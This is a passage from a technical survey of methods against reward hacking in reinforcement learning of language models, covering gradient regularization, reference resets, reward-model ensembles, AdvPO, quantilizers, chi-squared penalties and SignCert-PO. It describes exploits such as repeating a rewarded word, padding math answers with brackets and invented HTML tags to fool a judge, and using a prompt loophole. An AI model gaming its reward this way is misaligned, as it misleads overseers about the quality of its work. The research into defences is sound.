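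The post's author looked for such peaks in the model's parameter space by finding the direction in which the training objective curves most, moving a trained policy's parameters along it, and recording how the objective changed. In this test, every "Nietzsche" added 1 to the reward, with no upper limit, and the policies learned to repeat the word endlessly.

Very close to the trained policies, the objective's curvature was similar with and without the exploitable bonus. Over larger distances, the objective fell much further around the exploiting policies than around the honest policies. The contrast was strongest when only the last layer of the network changed, which barely affected the honest policies' objective but made the exploiting policies' objective drop sharply on one side.

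These measurements fit the hypothesis, but they cover only one crude exploit, and a policy that only repeats a word may depend unusually heavily on its last layer. The author also warns that values of the objective aren't comparable between runs because the advantages they depend on shift during training, which makes the height of the mountain hard to interpret.

The pattern may weaken as models improve, because a capable enough cheater can recover from mistakes, and its exploit is then no longer a sharp peak. One reader illustrated the pattern with a math exam, where a tired student who does the math might get 60% instead of 80%, but a tired cheater gets caught and scores zero. To show how capability changes this, the reader gave the example of landing a plane on an aircraft carrier, which is precarious for a pilot who takes ten seconds to react but safe for one who takes a tenth of a second.

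Another reader found it "a bit hacky" to flip the sign of the update and proposed smoothing the reward, so that each response's reward is the average score of many slightly edited versions of it. Suppose an exploit scores 10, but only one in 20 of its edited versions keeps that score and the others score 0. Its smoothed reward is 0.5, less than that of an honest response whose versions all score about 0.7. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a related idea to image generators, training them with gradients from a flattened reward model.

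### Penalizing the gradient

Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward as it is and penalize the steepness of the training objective. If $J$ is the policy's average proxy reward, gradient regularization maximizes

$$J(\phi) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. Computing the gradient of the second term exactly would require second derivatives, so they estimate it with two ordinary gradients. Let $g_1$ be the gradient of the loss, which is $-J$. They move the parameters by a tiny amount $\varepsilon g_1$, in the direction that makes the loss worse, and compute the gradient $g_2$ there using the same responses. The update then follows

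$$g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_2 - g_1)$$

If the slope changes quickly over that tiny distance, the second term is large. Computing the additional gradient adds relatively little time in practice. In one math experiment, it raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

In the math experiments, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, so the formula reduces to $g_2$, the gradient at the shifted point. Using this gradient is close to sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an older technique for finding flat solutions. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) uses SAM in reinforcement learning for a different purpose, to keep a model exploring a broader range of reasoning paths.

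The gradient regularization penalty is zero at the top of any smooth peak, however sharp, because the gradient there is zero. The policy with the highest proxy reward therefore also has the highest penalized reward. Gradient regularization can change which peak a training run reaches and how soon, but unlike a cap or a KL penalty, it cannot change which policy is best.

### From flatness to an accurate reward

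Ackermann and colleagues give a theoretical argument that flat peaks are places where the proxy reward is more accurate. It has three steps.

The first step is a known result that penalizing the gradient steers training toward flat peaks in parameter space.

The second connects parameters to responses. The argument treats a response as a point in a continuous space, and the policy as a mean response plus normally distributed noise $Z$. It also assumes that the slope of the proxy reward changes at a limited rate $M$. On a flat peak, shifting the mean response by up to a distance $D$ lowers the average proxy reward by at most a small amount $h$. The slope at the mean response is then at most

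$$G = \frac{h}{D} + \frac{MD}{2} + M\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|$$

Two responses form a sharp pair if they are within a distance $\delta$ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than $K$. At least one response in a sharp pair must be more than $(K/\delta - G)/M$ from the mean. A flatter peak has a smaller $h$ and thus a smaller $G$, which increases this minimum distance and makes sharp pairs rarer.

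The third step assumes that the true reward changes gradually, by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The true rewards of a sharp pair then differ by at most $L\delta$, so if $K$ is larger than that, the proxy must be wrong about the pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the proxy's average prediction error exceeds that of the true reward by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P(\text{sharp pair})$$

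where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $K = 3$ and $L\delta = 0.5$, the proxy predicts that people would prefer one response at least 95% of the time, when the real figure is at most 62%. If a tenth of all pairs are like this, the excess error is at least 0.022.

Sharp pairs prove that the proxy is inaccurate, but a proxy without them can still be inaccurate, because it can overrate a whole group of similar responses by the same amount.

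Its assumptions also fit poorly with language models, which generate discrete tokens and have no obvious measure of distance between responses. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, for instance using the model's internal representations. They acknowledge that the true reward in a math problem may not change gradually. Changing one digit can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so honest solutions are also sharp peaks in reward.

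The experiments do show the predicted correlation. During one summarization run, the size of the gradient, the sharpness of the peak and the reward model's prediction error fell together once the reward had leveled off. In another, strong gradient regularization reduced the prediction error below its value at the start of training, which neither a KL penalty nor reference resets did. (Part of such a drop could have a duller cause. The error also falls when a policy's responses differ more in quality, since that makes them easier to compare.)

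### Results with a learned reward model

Ackermann and colleagues included gradient regularization in their instruction-following experiments. They tuned each method separately and stopped each run early. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and later judged the results, so its judgments served as the true reward. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred a trained model's response to a reference response.

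| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

For the middle size, they repeated the whole procedure, including training the reward model, for a total of three runs per method. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points. Resets did best in the run with the most accurate reward model.

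Slower learning can't explain these gains. Runs with gradient regularization reached their stopping points in 9 to 22 minutes, while those with a KL penalty took 20 to 41. Part of the difference comes from the learning rate, which was higher for gradient regularization after tuning. Still, gradient regularization learned faster and ended with a better policy, so it did more than delay a decline.

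### A judge that brackets could fool

The largest effects come from grade-school math problems, where Ackermann and colleagues compared rewards from a program that checked the final answer with rewards from a small language model that saw the correct answer and rated each solution from 1 to 5. The table gives the accuracy on test problems after training.

| Method | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
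|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Models had learned to fill their answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge scored highly. In a run with the smaller model, the size of the gradient rose just as this behavior started, so it might serve as a warning sign when nobody can measure the true reward.

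The table somewhat overstates the advantage of gradient regularization because it shows accuracy at the end of training, and the smaller model's accuracy had peaked early in the unregularized run. The KL penalty had a single strength, carried over from other experiments without tuning, so a better choice might have narrowed the gap, though the strength of the gradient regularization was also untuned. The smaller model still did 15 points worse with the judge than with the program, so regularization made up for only some of the judge's flaws.

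Gradient regularization helped even when a program checked the answers. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to how they combined rewards. A correct answer earned up to 2 points and correct formatting up to 3, and unregularized training concentrated on the formatting. With regularization, the model followed the format slightly less well but solved more problems.

Ackermann and colleagues saw a similar shift on harder math problems. Without regularization, accuracy in the most difficult categories peaked at about 15% and then fell to 14%, while accuracy in the easiest ones stayed high. With regularization, accuracy in the most difficult categories reached 16%. They count this shift as a mild form of reward hacking, but no response received an undeserved score. Gradient regularization may therefore be a better way to train in general, with resistance to exploits as one benefit.

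### Why reference resets help

Reference resets, which restart the KL penalty from the current policy, also passed the equal-KL test in the summarization experiments. When Ackermann and colleagues plotted the gold score against KL divergence, no fixed penalty strength from 0.03 to 0.08 matched the resets. In one comparison, a run with resets had about the same proxy reward after 1,200 steps as a run with a weaker fixed penalty but a significantly higher gold score, so the two runs had found different ways to earn that proxy reward.

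Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to flatness. The gradient jumps after each reset, then shrinks as training continues after the reward levels off. Each round therefore ends on a flatter peak, where the next round starts. Training longer between resets produced a better tradeoff between gold score and KL divergence, which fits this account, though it also took many more steps.

Resets might instead work by weakening the penalty over time. If that were the only reason, gradually reducing the penalty's strength should work just as well. Doing so clearly beat a fixed penalty but didn't match resets. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets do better because they hold the policy near the good region it has already found, whereas the gradually reduced penalty is still based on distance from the initial policy. That benefit could exist whether or not the region is flat, and the experiment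 doesn't separate it from the effect of flatness.

Resets changed DPO's win rates by less than 2 percentage points in either direction. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that DPO has no sharp peaks to avoid because it uses no separate reward model.

### Flat but wrong

Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method, gradient regularization, may favor peaks in the proxy reward that are flat but incorrect. If a proxy reward has such peaks, the method could even cause reward hacking, and a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They didn't see this in their experiments and knew of no proxy rewards with such peaks.

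Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) offer a possible example in *Reward Under Attack*. They studied models that grade math solutions step by step, and searched for tokens that would raise a flawed solution's score. For one grader, adding 100 tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and the scores stayed high after small changes to those tokens. The volume under the reward surface was 2.2 times as large around these tokens as around random ones, and Tiwari and colleagues describe the peaks as wide and stable. But that volume depends on a peak's height as well as its width, and they varied the tokens instead of a policy's parameters. So the result shows that high scores for bad reasoning can withstand small changes to the tokens, but not that gradient regularization would lead a policy to such scores.

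Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math problems with a loophole in the prompt that let it earn the reward without solving the problem. They measured the true reward on problems without the loophole.

| Method | Best true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
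|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

After one pass, gradient regularization seems to have doubled the true reward. The difference disappears after two passes, and the best true reward was nearly the same with and without regularization, so the method only delayed reward hacking in this case.

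The results may differ from the judge experiments because the exploits are different. Fooling a judge with brackets and invented tags probably takes a fairly specific pattern. A loophole in the prompt can work however the model words its response, so the peak may be broad, and a penalty on sharpness would then have little effect. This is a guess, because Deng and colleagues didn't measure the sharpness of their exploit.

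Their own method kept the true reward above 0.5 through both passes. It trains the model briefly on clean examples, finds the main directions in which the parameters move, and then restricts reinforcement learning to those directions. Unlike GAA or gradient regularization, it uses trustworthy data as well as the flawed reward. The study is preliminary and covers only one model and one loophole.

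## Pessimistic rewards

Pessimism lowers each score by its uncertainty, so a high reward counts fully only where there is good evidence for it. If an exploit scores 10 because the reward model's training data contained nothing like it, pessimism would remove most of that reward, while a response similar to the training data would keep nearly all of its reward. The method depends on an uncertainty estimate that is large for exploits and small for honest responses.

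### Lower confidence bounds

The principle comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything new. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain what goes wrong when such an agent picks the action with the highest estimated reward. Suppose one action has an average reward of 0.5 and appears in 1,000 trials in the dataset. Another 100 actions have an average reward of 0 and appear in one trial each, and the noise in every trial has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 single-trial estimates will typically be around 2.5, so the agent almost always picks an action with an average reward of 0. Each estimate is unbiased, but picking the highest one favors actions whose rewards are overestimated.

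The remedy is to rank actions by a lower confidence bound, $\hat r(a) - \Gamma(a)$, where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward and $\Gamma$ is a margin of error. With a margin of four standard errors, the good action's bound is about 0.37. A worthless action would need a trial reward above 4.37 to rank higher, and the chance that any of the 100 worthless actions gets one is less than 0.1%.

The guarantee takes one line to prove if there is a single decision. Suppose every true reward $r(a)$ lies within $\Gamma(a)$ of its estimate. Let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest lower bound and $a^*$ the action that is really best. Then

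$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \;\ge\; r(a^*) - 2\,\Gamma(a^*)$$

The agent loses at most twice the margin of error on the best action, however uncertain the estimates for the other actions are, so the dataset only needs to cover the best action well. Jin and colleagues extend this to tasks with many steps, where the margins along the best policy's path add up. If the dataset covers that path well, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes.

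Two of the conditions are hard to meet with a learned reward. The margins have to hold for every action, including those far from the data, and the recorded rewards have to come from the real task. If annotators consistently overrate some kind of answer, more data will narrow the margin without correcting the overestimate.

### Ensembles of reward models

The usual way to get a margin of error for a reward model, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of such an ensemble:

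$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{penalized}} = r_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\operatorname{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_k)$$

Averaging isn't pessimistic, because one model that greatly overestimates the reward can still raise the average. The worst-case rule avoids an inflated reward as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate it. The variance penalty lowers the reward wherever the models' estimates differ, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

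They used the gold-model setup of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and five proxies that differed only in random seed. In some experiments they mislabeled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, the gold score did not decline under either pessimistic rule. With clean labels, both pessimistic rules and the plain average reached final gold scores up to about 30% higher than those of single reward models. With noisy labels the gain reached about 75%, but the gold score under the plain average eventually declined. Slower learning can't explain these gains, because best-of-n involves no training. Coste and colleagues calculate its KL divergence from $n$ alone, as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the methods were compared at equal KL divergence. But much of the gain comes from averaging,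 and pessimism mattered most when the labels were noisy.

In PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of strength 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered the final gold score considerably. As the theory would suggest, with noisy labels the disagreement between models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their average, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty. A policy that trains on the average evidently moves toward responses that fool some of the models.

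Running several reward models takes a lot of memory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead used one network with three output layers, which achieved gold scores similar to those of three separate models.

### The eight responses with a variance penalty

Suppose an ensemble scores the eight responses from the original example, and the average scores are the same as before. The variance is 16 for the exploit and 0.01 for each honest response. The exploit falls below the best honest response when

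$$10 - 16\lambda < 0.7 - 0.01\lambda, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda > \frac{9.3}{15.99} \approx 0.58$$

The table gives the exploit's reward and the resulting advantages, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| $\lambda$ | Exploit's reward | Advantage of the exploit | Advantage of the best honest response | Advantage of the worst honest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +8.4 | −0.9 | −1.5 |
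| 0.1 | 8.4 | +7.0 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 1 | −6.0 | −5.6 | +1.1 | +0.5 |

Unlike a cap, a large enough penalty reverses the update on the exploit, but the change is abrupt. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the exploit is still the most strongly reinforced response. At $\lambda = 1$ its very negative reward lowers the group's average so much that even the worst honest response has a positive advantage.

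The right $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the rewards, because variance is measured in squared units. If all the scores were ten times as large, the threshold would fall from 0.58 to 0.058. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values worked well in their experiments, but those values may not suit another reward model.

The worst-case rule has no such setting, but it fails in this example. If five scores have an average of 10 and a variance of 16, the lowest possible score is 2, which occurs when four models give 12 and one gives 2. The exploit would still outrank every honest response. The rule works better when only one model scores the exploit too highly. If one model gives it 10 and the other four give it 0.3, its worst-case reward is 0.3 but its average is 2.24.

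Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. If $p$ is the distribution of plausible rewards for a response and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, the pessimistic reward is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right] \;\approx\; \text{mean} - \frac{\text{variance}}{2\beta}$$

$\tilde r$ approaches the average as $\beta$ grows and the worst case as $\beta$ shrinks. Keeping only the first two terms gives the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. The threshold of $\lambda = 0.58$ then corresponds to $\beta = 0.86$. A typical $\beta$ of 0.01 corresponds to $\lambda = 50$, where the approximation is poor. The exact formula never goes below the lowest score in the ensemble, but the variance penalty can go far below it, as the −6 in the table shows.

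### When every model makes the same mistake

Disagreement between reward models reveals an exploit only if some of them give it a low reward. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how often this happens. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and then turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering helpfully, and writing summaries consistent with a news article.

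All 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about responses chosen to score well. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time on the first two tasks. Models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same responses. An ensemble whose members differ only in their fine-tuning, like the one in Coste and colleagues' experiments, is therefore less diverse than it looks.

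In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task, responses picked by an ensemble with varied pretraining beat those of the initial policy 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for the average single model. In PPO, Eisenstein and colleagues trained at many KL penalty strengths until the runs had roughly converged. Ensembles with varied pretraining gave the best tradeoff between reward and KL divergence. Pessimism contributed little to this, since the combination rules performed similarly, the plain average was usually at or near the top, and the worst-case rule was generally inferior.

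(Because a reward model's scores have no natural zero, the minimum across several models can be meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained the models to keep their scores centered near zero.)

The ensembles still failed to prevent five kinds of reward hacking that all their members rewarded. On the helpfulness task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although it was about 8% among both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. Summaries trained for consistency became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

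Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses on the borderline between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Suppose each model's error has a shared part with variance $s^2$ and an individual part with variance $t^2$. Averaging $k$ models reduces the error's variance to $s^2 + t^2/k$, and their disagreement measures only $t^2$, so adding models neither removes nor reveals the shared part. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that, as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the best policy for the models' average reward, which includes any bias they share.

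In the example of the eight responses, if all five models give the exploit a reward of about 10, its variance might be 0.01, the same as for the honest responses. The penalty is then equal for all eight responses and cancels out at every $\lambda$. This problem is most severe when a program computes the reward. Five copies of the KernelBench timer would have agreed completely, because they would all have missed the work on the extra streams.

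### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, its features $e$, and its last layer multiplies them by a set of weights to produce the score. Their method, AdvPO, treats the features as reliable and the weights as uncertain, because the weights come entirely from the preference data. The margin of error is

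$$U = b\,\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \kappa I + \sum_{i} e_i e_i^\top$$

where the sum runs over all responses in the preference data, $\kappa$ is a small constant, and $b$ sets the overall size. Jin and colleagues use a margin of the same form for problems in which rewards are linear in known features. To see how it works, suppose $\kappa = 1$ and each training response has a single feature of size 1. If 9,999 responses had the first feature and three had the second, a new response with the first feature has a margin of $0.01b$ and one with the second a margin of $0.5b$.

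This measures distance from the training data directly, which ensembles do badly. In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, the margin grew as the proxy and gold scores moved apart. It tracked the gap better than disagreement among three smaller reward models did, particularly on summaries. But the supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, and the margin covers only errors in the last layer's weights. An exploit whose features resemble those of good responses would still get a small margin. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* derives its penalty on unusual features from a similar pessimistic argument, but uses the initial policy's responses instead of the preference data.

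AdvPO doesn't subtract the margin from each response's reward. It looks for the one set of weights, within the plausible range, that makes the policy look worst on average compared with some reference responses, such as good answers written by people. The resulting penalty on the whole policy is

$$b\,\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$$

where $g$ is the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and those of the reference responses. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately. Suppose half of a policy's responses have an unfamiliar feature at +1 and half at −1, and the reference responses average zero. Weights that make the first half look worse make the second half look better, so the shared penalty is zero. Separate penalties would assume the worst about both halves, although no single set of weights could justify that.

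But a shared worst case can also be too pessimistic about particular responses. Ono and colleagues point out that it pushes the policy in a single direction, regardless of which responses have reliable scores. In AdvPO, a response's penalty depends on how far its features point along $g$. If the policy has started writing longer answers than the references, the least favorable weights might penalize length. A long answer whose high rank is certain then loses as much reward as one whose rank is doubtful, while a short answer that exploits an unrelated flaw may lose none.

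Zhang and colleagues added the reference responses to keep AdvPO from becoming too pessimistic, and they made a big difference on summaries. The table shows how often AdvPO's responses won and lost against other methods' responses, as judged by GPT-4 and human annotators. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent | Dialogue: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
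| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| Same margins, separate penalties | 36% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

On summaries, AdvPO's lead over PPO shrinks from 57 percentage points to 16 when PPO also gets the reference responses, so most of the lead came from the extra information those responses give about what a good summary looks like. AdvPO also did better than an ensemble in four of six later tests by Ono and colleagues.

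### Quantilizers

Every method so far needs an estimate of uncertainty, and that estimate can fail on the very responses the policy learns to favor. A more cautious approach limits how much more likely any response can become, whatever its score. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study one such method, quantilization, from a 2016 paper by Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer picks at random among the high-scoring options instead of taking the highest.

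For a language model, this could mean taking the top fraction $q$ of the initial policy's responses by proxy reward and sampling from them in their original proportions. No response then becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. If $c(y) \ge 0$ is the harm a response does, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy. With $q = 1\%$, an exploit that starts at one in a million can make up at most 0.01% of responses, even if it scores a billion. This bound doesn't require anyone to recognize the exploit or to choose the height of a cap.

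Everitt and colleagues prove a guarantee for agents that move between states, where the observed reward is false in some states. They first show that any such guarantee requires some assumption about the errors. If any pattern of errors is possible, then for every set of observed rewards there are two explanations in which the true rewards are exact opposites. No agent can tell them apart, so in the worst case every agent's regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

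They then assume that at most $m$ of $N$ states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. Specifically, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the states have a true reward of at least $\delta$. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. The chance of picking a corrupt state is at most $m/((1-\delta)N)$, and any other choice is worth at least $\delta$. The best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{m/N}$, which limits the average regret per step to

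$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{m/N}\right)^2$$

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have regret close to 1, because it may settle in a corrupt state.

Randomness alone doesn't provide this protection. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment in which almost every action leads to one corrupt state, so an agent that sometimes acts at random still ends up there. The language-model version has a similar weakness, because it protects only against exploits that are rare in the initial policy. If that policy writes lists 8% of the time and lists score highest, a quantilizer with $q = 10\%$ would write them 80% of the time.

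### Chi-squared regularization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, get a similar limit by changing the penalty on the policy's movement. The chi-squared divergence measures that movement by

$$D_{\chi^2} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \pi_0(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right)^2$$

At the optimum with a KL penalty, a response's probability grows exponentially with its reward. With a chi-squared penalty of strength $\beta$, the growth is only linear:

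$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = 1 + \frac{r(y) - \bar r}{\beta}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the initial policy's average reward. (If the right side would be negative for some responses, their probability is zero and $\bar r$ shifts to compensate.) The table again uses the example of an exploit that starts with a probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1 when everything else earns 0.

| $\beta$ | Exploit's final share with a KL penalty | Growth with a chi-squared penalty | Exploit's final share with a chi-squared penalty |
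|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 6 times | 0.0006% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 11 times | 0.0011% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 21 times | 0.0021% |

Comparing the penalties at equal values of $\beta$ isn't fair, since a policy that barely moves is always safe. A better comparison uses the earlier example, in which good honest responses score 1 and the exploit scores 10. A KL penalty of any strength left the good responses below 3%. With a chi-squared penalty and $\beta = 0.01$, they reach 99.9% and the exploit 0.1%, at a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. So in this example the chi-squared penalty raises the frontier without a cap, because an exploit with ten times the reward grows only about ten times as much. The penalty still has to be strong enough, since at $\beta = 0.00001$ the exploit would make up more than 90% of responses.

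The chi-squared divergence also has a direct connection to uncertainty. Let $C$ be the average of $\pi/\pi_0$ over the new policy's responses, which equals $1 + 2D_{\chi^2}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|\text{error}| \;\le\; \sqrt{C}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\text{error}^2\big]}$$

If a reward model's typical error is 0.1 on the initial policy's responses and $C$ is 100, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most 1. KL divergence gives no such bound. In the heavy-tailed example based on *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a policy that earns a reward of a million once in 100,000 responses has a KL divergence of only 0.0003 but a $C$ of about 100 million.

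Huang and colleagues turn this into a training method, χPO, which changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, χPO uses $\pi/\pi_0 + \log(\pi/\pi_0)$. They prove that with $n$ preference comparisons and a well-chosen $\beta$, its true reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most an amount proportional to

$$\sqrt{C^*/n}$$

where $C^*$ is the value of $C$ for that comparison policy. As in the guarantee for lower confidence bounds, only the coverage of the good policy matters. For DPO, the corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

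The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with a true reward between 0 and $R$, so it doesn't cover systematic mistakes by annotators. The bound's constant factor grows as $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 for $R = 5$, so the theorem is more informative about how the loss shrinks with data than about how large the loss is. The best $\beta$ also depends on quantities that developers can't observe.

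### When a good response is merely unfamiliar

Pessimism penalizes a real breakthrough as much as an exploit if the reward estimates for both are equally uncertain. If the response scoring 10 in the example had been excellent but unlike anything in the training data, its variance might also have been 16, and the same $\lambda$ would have suppressed it. The guarantee for lower confidence bounds doesn't rule this out, because it only limits the loss to twice the margin of error on the best action, and that margin is large when the best action is unfamiliar.

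Pessimistic rewards can steer training away from responses that are better on average, even when the uncertainty is real. Suppose a new kind of response is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. Its average is 5 and its variance is 25, so with $\lambda = 0.6$ its reward is $5 - 0.6 \times 25 = -10$. Training would favor a familiar response worth 0.7, although the new one is worth about seven times as much on average.

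Limits on growth have a similar drawback, because they also restrict rare correct answers. With $q = 0.1\%$, a correct answer that the initial policy gives once in 100,000 tries can't exceed 1% of responses. Repeating the procedure from the new policy would let the answer become more common, but each repetition also multiplies the limit on exploits by 1,000.

A softer penalty could reduce this drawback. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) scales rewards down by a factor that grows with uncertainty instead of subtracting a penalty. Positive rewards stay positive, so unfamiliar successes are still rewarded, but so are unfamiliar exploits. If rewards can be negative, this discount would also penalize bad responses less when their rewards are uncertain.

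Conservative training in one stage may not prevent reward hacking in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained more conservatively on fixed data did more reward hacking when they later trained online. The online stage maximized an ensemble's average score with no penalty for disagreement, and the policy soon found responses that some of the ensemble's models scored too highly. The result leaves open whether a pessimistic reward in the online stage would have helped.

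The most direct way to avoid this drawback is to find out whether the unfamiliar response is good. In online reinforcement learning, where an agent can try an action and see its true reward, algorithms often add the margin of error to the estimated reward instead of subtracting it, because trying an overrated action corrects the estimate. With a learned reward, trying the response again only returns the same doubtful score, so someone has to collect new preference labels. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which labeling the examples an ensemble disagreed on worked no better than labeling examples chosen at random. The ensemble's disagreement was only weakly related to its actual errors, which Gleave and Irving attributed partly to its members all starting from the same language model.

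## Weighting responses by the reliability of their scores

A high score can come from an exploit or from an unusually good response, so some researchers look for other evidence to distinguish them. For example, they check whether a slightly different reward model would have reversed the update, or whether the response resembles anything in the reward model's training data.

### Advantages with the wrong sign

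In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Advantage Sign Robustness*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) assume that reward hacking often happens because bad responses get positive advantages. Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily the sign of each response's advantage could flip and weights the response accordingly.

The estimate uses only the last layer of the reward model, as AdvPO's does. If $h_j$ stands for a response's features, $\bar h$ for the group's average features and $w$ for the layer's weights, the advantage (without GRPO's division) is

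$$A_j = w^\top (h_j - \bar h)$$

Suppose the right weights differ from $w$ by a vector of length at most $\epsilon$. The advantage can then be wrong by at most $\epsilon\,\|h_j - \bar h\|$. The smallest error in the weights that could flip the sign is therefore

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}$$

Ono and colleagues call this the certified sign-preservation radius. SignCert-PO assumes the worst possible error of size $\epsilon$ for each response separately, which moves every advantage toward zero by $\epsilon$ times the feature distance. This is the same as multiplying the advantage by

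$$\rho_j = 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}$$

If the radius is smaller than $\epsilon$, the assumed error is large enough to flip the sign of the advantage, so the weight becomes negative. Training then discourages a response that scored above average, or encourages one that scored below average.

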